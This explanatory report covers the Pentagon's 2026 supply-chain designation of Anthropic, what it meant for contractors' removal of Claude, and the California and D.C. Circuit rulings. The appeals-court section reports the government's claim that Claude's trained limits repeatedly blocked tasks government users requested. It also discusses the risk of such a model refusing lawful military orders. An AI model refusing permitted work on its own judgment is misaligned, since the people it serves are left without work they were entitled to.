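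Smaller contractors often pay an outside firm to run their computers or security. Many were using Claude through such firms, which had built it into platforms shared by several customers, according to McCarter & English's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation*. The law firm advised contractors to ask these providers in writing about their use of Claude, and to assume that they themselves depended on it more than they thought.

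The Pentagon had the same difficulty with its own software. In March, Microsoft asked the California court to pause the designation. Its brief mentioned the department's use of Anthropic products "with and through Microsoft products", as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026). Microsoft argued that the ban would harm it and other contractors that had embedded Anthropic's technology deep in what they sold, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026).

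A contractor that finds a product with Claude inside needs to know whether it can turn Claude off or select another model. If it can, changing the settings may be enough to comply. Otherwise, the contractor has to replace the whole product or wait for the vendor to change it.

### Asking suppliers and filing the report

Prime contractors sent their subcontractors long questionnaires, some of which Mayer Brown described in July. The primes asked whether the subcontractor used Claude itself, whether anything it delivered ran on Claude, whether its vendors used Claude, whether it planned to adopt Claude later, and how quickly it could remove it. Some primes accepted only two answers: the subcontractor could certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and vendors had found no use of Claude, or it could admit to using Claude and attach a plan to remove it by a fixed date. A small company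 that had searched its own computers but was still waiting to hear from its vendors could not honestly give either answer.

Mayer Brown had seen a government form with a checkbox statement so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Breaking Defense did not report what was on AFRL's own form.

Some contractors may have had to report much sooner than August 1. Many federal contracts include FAR 52.204-30, a clause on banned suppliers that prime contractors must pass on to all their subcontractors. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", tell the contracting officer within three business days if it finds a banned product in its contract work, and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. It can also request a waiver for a particular program. However, the law firm Wiley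 noted in April, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under the act behind the clause. These duties therefore may not have applied, though a cautious contractor would have reported within three business days anyway.

A false answer could be worse than a late one, because many of the questionnaires ended with a certification that cited the False Statements Act. The act makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the federal government about something that matters to its decisions. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, but a manager who certifies a "comprehensive audit" after sending one email to the engineering department has made a false statement about the audit, whether or not anyone was using Claude.

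Mayer Brown advised contractors to certify only what they had checked. A good response would identify the contract and the Anthropic product, and explain where the company used it and how removing it would affect cost and schedule. If a demand went beyond the contract, the company could answer only for its defense work and say so in the response.

### Replacing Claude and removing it

Replacing the model is quicker than reconnecting everything around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", even on classified networks. But contractors would also have to rework internal tools, automated processes and prompts that they had written for Claude, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

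The replacement also needs testing, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. A contractor can reduce this risk by running both models on the same past tasks and comparing the results, but it has to do so before it removes Claude.

Security was another reason to delete Claude last. McCarter & English warned contractors not to rush to remove it from systems that hold classified or other sensitive government information, because a hasty change could weaken security faster than it solved the compliance problem. The firm recommended a formal review of each such change.

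### A worked example

In this invented example, a contractor writes missile software under an AFRL contract and sells navigation software to civilian customers. Its engineers use Claude Code on the missile contract. A subcontractor writes the manuals with a document program that sends text to Claude, though neither company knows this. The contractor's marketing staff use Claude to write brochures for the civilian customers. The notice arrives on Thursday, July 9.

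The engineers' use is the clearest case, since they are using an Anthropic product to do the work that AFRL is paying for. The company finds the subscription on Monday, July 13. If its contract contains the FAR clause, it tells the contracting officer by July 16, and it enters the same facts in AFRL's form. The government had conceded that the section 3252 designation did not forbid this use, but the company would be unwise to rely on that. According to Wiley, the government's lawyers added that the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to use Claude this way, though not under that designation. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* also pointed out that the FAR clause covers products a contractor uses "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if it never delivers them to the government.

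So the engineers have to switch to another assistant by September 1. It is unclear whether they must also remove code Claude has already written. The sensible course is to keep the code, list in the report which parts Claude helped write, and ask the contracting officer for a written answer.

The document program is more likely to cause trouble. The subcontractor has no account with Anthropic, so when the company asks, the subcontractor replies in good faith that it does not use Claude. It will learn that the program uses Claude only if it asks the program's vendor. Suppose the vendor replies on August 10, nine days after the company's report was due. If the company reported on August 1 that its subcontractor used no Anthropic products, it must now correct a false statement, but if it reported that one vendor had yet to reply, its report was accurate and only needs an update. In either case,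 22 days remain for the vendor to switch off Claude or for the subcontractor to find another program.

The marketing staff can probably keep Claude. AFRL is unlikely to have meant purely civilian work, and Kilpatrick thought contractors could rely on the government's concession in court on this point however the appeals turned out. The company could follow Mayer Brown's suggestion and explain in its response why the brochures fall outside the request. It should also give the marketing staff an account that the engineers can't use. If the same staff help write the company's next Air Force bid, though, their use of Claude is no longer purely civilian. Taft warned that contractors might have to disclose or undo the use of Claude in defense proposals.

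Some organizations didn't try to separate Pentagon-funded work from their other work. *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026), a notice to researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, described the Pentagon's ban as covering the use of Claude "in connection with DOD funding." Yet it told everyone who had or expected such funding to stop using any Anthropic platform, with no exception for their other projects. The university posted the notice on September 2, the day after AFRL's deadline, but the notice did not mention AFRL.

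### Who paid for the change?

AFRL expected to modify some contracts, but the parts of the notice that Breaking Defense quoted did not promise contractors any money. A contractor that wanted to recover its costs would normally have to ask for an equitable adjustment, which is an increase in price or time to make up for a change the government caused.

McCarter & English thought contractors had a strong claim to payment. If the government forces a company to do its work differently, the company can ask to be paid for the change even when nobody has formally amended the contract. It also helped that the government had encouraged companies to adopt commercial AI and had put Claude on an approved vendor list. But the firm stressed that payment was not automatic. A contractor needed written direction from its contracting officer and a record of costs for each contract, and a complaint about general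 disruption would not be enough. When Congress earlier banned equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, contractors that logged their costs as they arose got paid, while most of those that tried to reconstruct them later did not.

The firm gave this advice in March, when contractors had little guidance beyond Hegseth's post and a short letter. AFRL's notice was much closer to the written direction they needed. A careful company would still have asked the contracting officer to confirm that the notice applied to its contract. General Atomics' suppliers were in a weaker position, because the company had told them its letter did not authorize any change to their orders.

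In the invented example, the company could claim the hours its engineers spent retesting software for the missile contract, but it could not charge AFRL for the costs of its marketing department giving up Claude as a precaution.

Who pays also depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, which is common in research, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses, so AFRL may end up paying much of the bill without a dispute. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays unless it wins an adjustment.

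Small companies probably had the most to lose. McCarter & English wrote that many of them relied on AI to prepare the paperwork for the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, and that some might not be able to afford certification without it. That seems too pessimistic about companies that were free to switch to another model, though switching would still have cost them money.

### Contractors that had already dropped Claude

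Some companies had started this work months before AFRL wrote to contractors. The Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin about Claude on February 25, two days before Hegseth's deadline. In early March, Capital Brief cited a Reuters report that Lockheed and other contractors were likely to remove Anthropic's technology from their supply chains.

Smaller companies moved just as fast. Alexander Harstrick's firm, J2 Ventures, had invested in ten companies that worked with the Pentagon, and he said these companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases." By his account, they had withdrawn Claude only from defense work, although Hegseth had told them in his post to end all business with Anthropic.

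*Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described compliance teams at other companies that took interim steps: they froze new uses of Claude, limited who could access it, separated accounts and data by contract, and sped up their trials of other models. A company that took these steps in March would have had most of its answers ready when AFRL's notice came in July.

### Was 54 days enough?

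The Pentagon's experience is the best available guide to how long the work takes. Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters on September 10 that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent quoted him as saying the change had "been great." Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier, and its users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster.

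Michael had every reason to present the change as a success, and others expected it to be harder. In February, a senior defense official told Axios that disentangling the military from Claude would be an "enormous pain." Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. (The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to email, so the comparison is not simply between Claude and its rivals.)

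These accounts can all be true, because a change can go well and still take more than six months. When Michael spoke, 188 days after the date on Davies's first memo, a tenth of the classified work was unfinished.

In its March brief, Microsoft complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but applied the designation to contractors immediately, according to GeekWire. Davies's memo, which senior Pentagon leaders received the day before Microsoft filed the brief, gave contractors the same 180 days as the department. But a company that first learned of the requirement from AFRL's notice had less than a third of that time to comply.

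Most contractors had a simpler job than the Pentagon because they could choose new software for their ordinary office computers without waiting for military approval. Fifty-four days was probably enough for a company whose engineers only used Claude to help write code, but probably too short for one that had built Claude into a product on a classified network, where the replacement would need a security review before use.

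## Was the demand lawful?

As of July 9, AFRL could lawfully stop using Claude, and it could probably also bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. It could not lawfully make them give up Claude in business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's lawsuits challenged decisions from February and March, not AFRL's notice, so these conclusions are based on the two statutes Hegseth used and judges' rulings on them.

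### The two statutes

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack military systems through the global technology industry. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, but only to guard against a risk from "an adversary." A 2012 Pentagon instruction described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but the statute does not require him to warn the supplier first. A supplier can challenge the decision in federal district court, as Anthropic did in California.

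Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment called "rarely used." It lets the head of an agency act against a risk from "any person," including the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt its use. The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and bar its own contractors from using that supplier in subcontracts for the agency's work.

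The supplier gets more protection in return. The agency head must give it notice and a chance to respond before deciding, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) may review the decision, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit set out these rules in its September opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse keeps in its file on the case.

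| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Work affected | National security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required first, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Position on July 9 | Blocked by an injunction | In force |

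### What AFRL could demand on July 9

Judge Lin's March 26 injunction blocked the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When AFRL wrote to its contractors, Lin had not yet heard final arguments in her case, which Parloff covered three weeks later.

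The D.C. Circuit, however, had refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced part of the order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges compared the harm on each side without deciding whether Hegseth had applied the law correctly. They concluded that Anthropic mainly stood to lose money, while a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They also found that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and put the case on a fast schedule. The order was therefore a smaller victory than Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, suggested when he called it "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

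Nobody disputed AFRL's power to stop using Claude on its own computers, and Lin's injunction left that power alone.

AFRL needed authority under section 4713 to keep Claude out of contractors' work. According to the April order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case, the department had barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work. Hegseth had made the determination for the whole department, so AFRL could take any action that determination covered without making its own.

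It is less clear that section 4713 covered everything AFRL asked for. The statute fits well if a contractor delivers a program to AFRL that sends requests to Claude, because Anthropic is then helping to provide what the government bought. If the contractor's engineers only use Claude Code under an ordinary license, the contractor could argue that it bought a tool rather than hired a subcontractor. In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether the government had yet taken any specific action of the kind the statute allows. The court had not answered that question by July.

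AFRL had no legal basis for restricting a contractor's unrelated business. Lin had blocked Hegseth's attempt to do that, the government's lawyers had conceded that no statute supported it, and the D.C. Circuit noted in April that the department had not forbidden contractors to use Claude in work for other customers. If AFRL meant "anywhere in their systems" to include a contractor's civilian work, that part of its demand was unlawful.

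AFRL's early deadline is easier to defend. Davies had ordered components to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the September opinion. The 180 days were therefore an outer limit, and an office that asked for the work sooner was following her instructions. (The quotation is from her March memo, but the April memo was almost identical.)

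### Could a letter change a contract?

Neither court decided whether AFRL's notice could bind a contractor whose contract did not mention Anthropic. The Pentagon's documents suggest that the notice alone could not. Davies told officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts, which would have been unnecessary if her memo had already changed them. AFRL also left time for contract modifications, which only a contracting officer can sign.

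A contractor could therefore have asked its contracting officer for a formal direction before removing anything. But few companies would have wanted to insist on one with a customer whose next contract they hoped to win.

A letter can still have legal consequences without amending a contract. The government argued that Hegseth's February post was not a final decision that a court could review, partly because he lacked the authority to issue such an order. Lin disagreed after considering who had issued the post, how definite it was and whether it demanded immediate compliance. She wrote that the government's argument would let officials escape review by exceeding their powers. AFRL is far junior to the secretary's office, but it also gave contractors a definite instruction and a date. A judge might well have treated its notice as a decision that a contractor could challenge.

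### Lin's judgment of August 27

Lin decided the California case five days before AFRL's removal deadline. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims at summary judgment, without a trial.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the second point. It argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no protected speech, but Lin held that Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should go in using AI, which is a matter of public concern.

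She relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk had grown. The president and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. This was its strongest argument, because a customer is normally free to drop a supplier that won't accept its terms. Lin found that the evidence suggested otherwise. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and in that time it had cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised Claude. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. On that theory, Anthropic could not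 have avoided the designation by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms.

Courts often give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer or employer. Lin held that this rule did not apply because an ordinary customer cannot tell other companies whom to trade with. At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

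Her due process finding concerned the lack of warning. Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work before it could see or answer the reasons. Lin thought a warning would have mattered, because Michael had based his assessment on a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models, and the company could easily have corrected it. She saw no emergency that justified skipping the warning. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company" without proper notice.

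Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth said that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

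Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. She also pointed to the government's later conduct: officials had been discussing since April how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for the government on one claim against five civilian agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps. Her ruling let the Pentagon choose any AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, but barred it from enforcing the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's commercial ban. She refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction for seven days.

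Part of the judgment nearly covered AFRL's notice. Lin held that the Pentagon had no lawful authority for the order, issued in reliance on Hegseth's post and the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products. In the record before her, that order was Davies's March memo. AFRL was carrying out the April version, which Lin did not discuss. A contractor could have argued that the two memos were the same order with one phrase missing. The Pentagon could have answered that the April memo rested on section 4713, which Lin had no power to review. The Pentagon's answer seems stronger for work done under its contracts, but it would not have justified a demand about civilian business.

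### The appeals court's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1, four days before the Pentagon's own removal deadline. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, whether the department or its contractors used it.

Their main reason was that Anthropic builds limits into Claude. The company blocks it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, for example, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm. According to the opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse file, these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The department and Anthropic had also disagreed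 over whether the company's contract terms barred a use of Claude in an overseas operation. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. On speech, it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. On due process, it found that the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Whether the notice was prompt is open to argument. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company received the notice on March 4 but the determination itself on March 19, ten days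 after it had sued.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but it almost certainly left out a "not," since that argument would support the majority.) Her comment at the May hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), suggests why she disagreed: "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness."

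Malice matters because of the statute's wording. Sabotage and "maliciously" adding an unwanted function both require bad intent, but "otherwise manipulate" might not. Those words cover Claude's training if they include any design choice that can stop a product from working as the customer wants, but if they mean something like sabotage, they don't cover a limit that the supplier has openly described. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind. The criticism has merit because the broad reading could let an agency call many ordinary safety features a security risk.

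### Could Claude fail in a military operation?

The government can argue that relying on Claude is a security risk without claiming that Anthropic is an enemy. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that the tool will work. A model with its own trained principles might refuse a lawful order because it has misunderstood the situation, and nobody can renegotiate with the supplier in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon also relied on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, any of which might be more restrictive than the last.

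Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. After Lin's judgment, he wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." He agreed with her that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review.

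Anthropic answered, as it had in California, that it had no technical control over a model once the Pentagon deployed it. The refusals were also weaker evidence than they seemed. In the incident the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

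Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued in May that if the Pentagon still found Claude unsuitable, it could simply decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The majority's worry is reasonable, because testers cannot try every situation that might arise in a war. The danger of a refusal is a good reason not to depend on Claude in combat. But it is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic by law, because the government had conceded that other companies' models were no safer.

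Under Dunbar's alternative, contractors could still use Claude on Pentagon work after the Pentagon stopped buying it. Lin noted that ordinary rules forbid contractors to give subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription may well be one. The Pentagon might have prevented such use by adding a clause to each contract, which is roughly what Davies told officials to do. That would have taken longer than a designation, but contractors would have known exactly what they had agreed to.

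### How both rulings can stand

The government can obey both courts at once because they ruled on different designations. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and the commercial ban, while the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place. After September 25, a contractor still had to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon but could use it in work for anyone else.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary," while the D.C. Circuit only had to consider a risk from "any person." The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because Lin saw punishment for speech in the same dispute that Katsas and Rao saw as a failed contract negotiation. Neither court has to follow the other, since appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court could settle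 the matter if it took one of the cases.

The September ruling confirmed the power AFRL had most needed in July, but only after AFRL's deadline had passed. The ruling did not extend that power to contractors' civilian business. Even so, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

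### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's judgment and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

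A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. All three served under Democratic presidents, though the brief described the group as bipartisan. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the officials considered the designation a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before it began any formal process. They also argued that the department had never explained why it should have the capacity for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use it lawfully.

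The former officials warned that the ruling would threaten all defense contractors and that "no other court can revisit it." The Supreme Court could, but the officials were right that no other appeals court can reach a different answer on section 4713.

On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few requests for rehearing. No decision on the request had been reported by early December, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

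## Was the order reversed, and what happened after the deadline?

There is no reliable confirmation that anyone reversed the Air Force's order by withdrawing either the July 9 notice or the mid-July letter about weapons IT systems. The letter itself is unconfirmed. The Pentagon continued the wider removal and confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Could the Air Force have backed down?

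The government's later statements show that the Pentagon did not call off the entire removal. On July 30, James Harlow of the Justice Department told Judge Lin that the removal was continuing and would finish by September 30. According to Parloff, he added that if she sent the section 3252 designation back to the Pentagon, it would probably fix any procedural faults and reach the same decision.

On September 3, two days after AFRL's deadline and a week after Lin ruled against the government, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and "for the Defense Industrial Base" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Michael was correct in one sense, because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation. But he didn't mention that she had struck down the other designation,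 or that contractors could still use Claude in their civilian work.

Michael's post followed comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Lutnick does not control defense contracts, so his comments could not have released an Air Force contractor from the ban.

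A smaller reversal is harder to rule out. AFRL had chosen September 1 itself, so it could have given its contractors until September 29 without asking the Pentagon. It could have done this in a short email, and everything Harlow and Michael said would still have been true. An Air Force office could also have replaced a badly worded letter with a better one. If the letter had told companies to remove Claude from their civilian business, the office had a good legal reason to withdraw it. But having a reason to withdraw a letter is not evidence that any office did.

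Lin's 59-page order of August 27 does not settle the matter and does not mention an Air Force letter. She granted Anthropic's motion to consider evidence from outside the administrative record, the file of documents behind an agency's decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California identified two such pieces of evidence: Michael's March 4 email about being close to a deal, and a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, on how the Pentagon tests and runs Claude.

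Her silence means little, because the case concerned decisions made in February and March. When she asked Harlow in July whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, he objected partly because the question was about later events. He could have objected to a July letter to contractors for the same reason.

### How the story might have started

In its notice, AFRL told contractors who had answered an earlier request that they "may disregard this specific notice," Breaking Defense reported. AFRL meant only that they need not report twice, but a manager who saw that sentence alone in a forwarded email might have thought AFRL had dropped the demand.

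The story could also come from a real reversal in the spring, when the government reported that it had directed contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services. But that was three months before the July notice, and civilian agencies may have carried out most of the reversal.

Someone may also have mistaken a narrower interpretation of the order for a withdrawal. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was narrowed without being withdrawn. His lawyers stopped defending it, but Lin noted on August 27 that he had not rescinded it "to this day." An Air Force official could likewise have told a weapons maker by phone that a letter covered less than it appeared to, and the company might have called that a reversal.

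None of these explanations fully fits the story, because none involves the Air Force formally withdrawing an order to major contractors. The misread sentence is the simplest explanation, but it would apply only to AFRL's contractors.

### What a reversal would have left standing

Even a genuine reversal by the Air Force would have changed little, because the September 29 deadline came from Davies's memo, which the Air Force could not cancel.

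| If the Air Force had withdrawn | Contractors would still have had to deal with |
|---|---|
| Only the September 1 date | Removal by September 29 |
| The whole July 9 notice | Davies's memo, and any restriction already in their contracts |
| The mid-July letter, if it existed | The July 9 notice if they worked for AFRL, and the September 29 deadline |
| The service-wide order of May 21 | Davies's memo, which the Air Force still had to carry out |

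Dropping the September 1 date would have given contractors 28 more days. If a company had learned on August 10 that a supplier's document program used Claude, it would still have had to replace the program, but it would have had 50 days to do so instead of 22.

Withdrawing a letter would not have changed a contract either. If a contracting officer had already signed a modification banning Anthropic's products, the ban would have stayed in force until the officer signed another modification lifting it. A company that had already paid for a replacement would have had little reason to switch back, since Davies's deadline was only weeks away.

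In July, Breaking Defense warned that if the government lost either lawsuit, a judge could make defense agencies and their contractors undo much of the removal. The government lost in California on the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. But Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and did not order anyone to bring Claude back.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had been lining up other suppliers since the spring. Around the start of May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for its classified networks. It said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock," or dependence on one supplier, according to Dawn's *Pentagon expands AI partnerships, sidelines Anthropic*, which drew on Reuters reporting.

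Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. Their reluctance may have slowed the removal, but the Pentagon also had a technical reason for delay, because Claude was built into several of its systems.

On September 10, Michael gave a figure of about 90%, Vincent reported, but it covered only classified work, not the ordinary office networks from which Davies had also ordered Claude removed. The figure is also a poor measure of how much effort remained, because the last tenth could have been the hardest if the Pentagon moved the easy work first.

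The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 (2026) retold the BBC's story for the South Korean news site iNews24 in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Hronika.info's Russian-language account, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), added that the Pentagon had confirmed this in an official statement.

정 overstated the delay in writing that the removal finished about two months later than planned. Hegseth's six months ended on August 27, and the BBC published its story 39 days later. The removal missed Davies's September 29 deadline by six days at most, and may have met it, because the Pentagon could have removed the last of the software some days before the BBC reported it.

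Accounts conflict on whether the department canceled Anthropic's contracts, which is a separate question from whether it stopped using Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled them after notifying the company in March. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had not been seriously harmed, partly because its federal contracts had not been terminated. The government's statement is probably better evidence for the period before the August ruling, since its lawyers were in a position to know. It is unclear what later happened to the 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

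### Was Claude still in use a week earlier?

Hronika.info reported that the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still being actively used to analyze data the week before. 정 mentioned that the Pentagon had used Claude in Maven, but did not say whether it was still running there that week. If the BBC's sources meant Maven, their account is hard to reconcile with Vincent's September report that Maven had switched to other models months earlier.

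The dates partly reconcile the sources' account with the Pentagon's. October 5 was a Monday, so the week before began on September 28, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. Military analysts could have been using Claude that day and lost access by Wednesday. In that case, the sources were right about the last days of its use, the Pentagon was right that its use had ended, and the department had met its own deadline.

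This does not explain the earlier report about Maven. Maven is a large platform with many users, and Palantir may have changed the main model while some units or older workflows kept running on Claude. Michael's figures are consistent with this, since a tenth of the classified work had not moved by September 10. Or the sources may have been describing a different system.

Neither side is an ideal source. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and wanted to show that the military could manage without it. Former military personnel would normally have lost access to classified systems when they left, so they were probably repeating what colleagues had told them. Contractors who maintain the software would know more. The most likely explanation is that Maven had mostly switched by the summer and that some use of Claude continued, there or elsewhere, until about the deadline.

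The Pentagon's statement also does not make clear whether the National Security Agency was still using Mythos in October. The agency had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring. If it was still using the model, the Pentagon had not stopped using all of Anthropic's products. Harlow's other reason for not answering Lin's question about expanded use was that the answer would reveal confidential information about national security tools. Davies could also have granted exemptions for critical work, but it is unclear whether she did.

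### Did contractors remove it too?

The Pentagon's October statement was about its own use of Claude and did not show that contractors had finished removing Anthropic's software. The department can inspect its own networks and block Claude on them, but it usually cannot see what contractors' engineers run on company laptops. It had to rely on contractors to search their own systems and report honestly.

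For example, the Pentagon could require Palantir to remove Claude from the military's version of Maven. The government also wanted to stop Palantir's programmers from using Claude to write other software for the Pentagon, but removing it from Maven would not show whether they did. Palantir could also still lawfully offer Claude to civilian customers. Microsoft, one of the seven companies the Pentagon chose in May, was in a similar position because it also sold software that included Claude.

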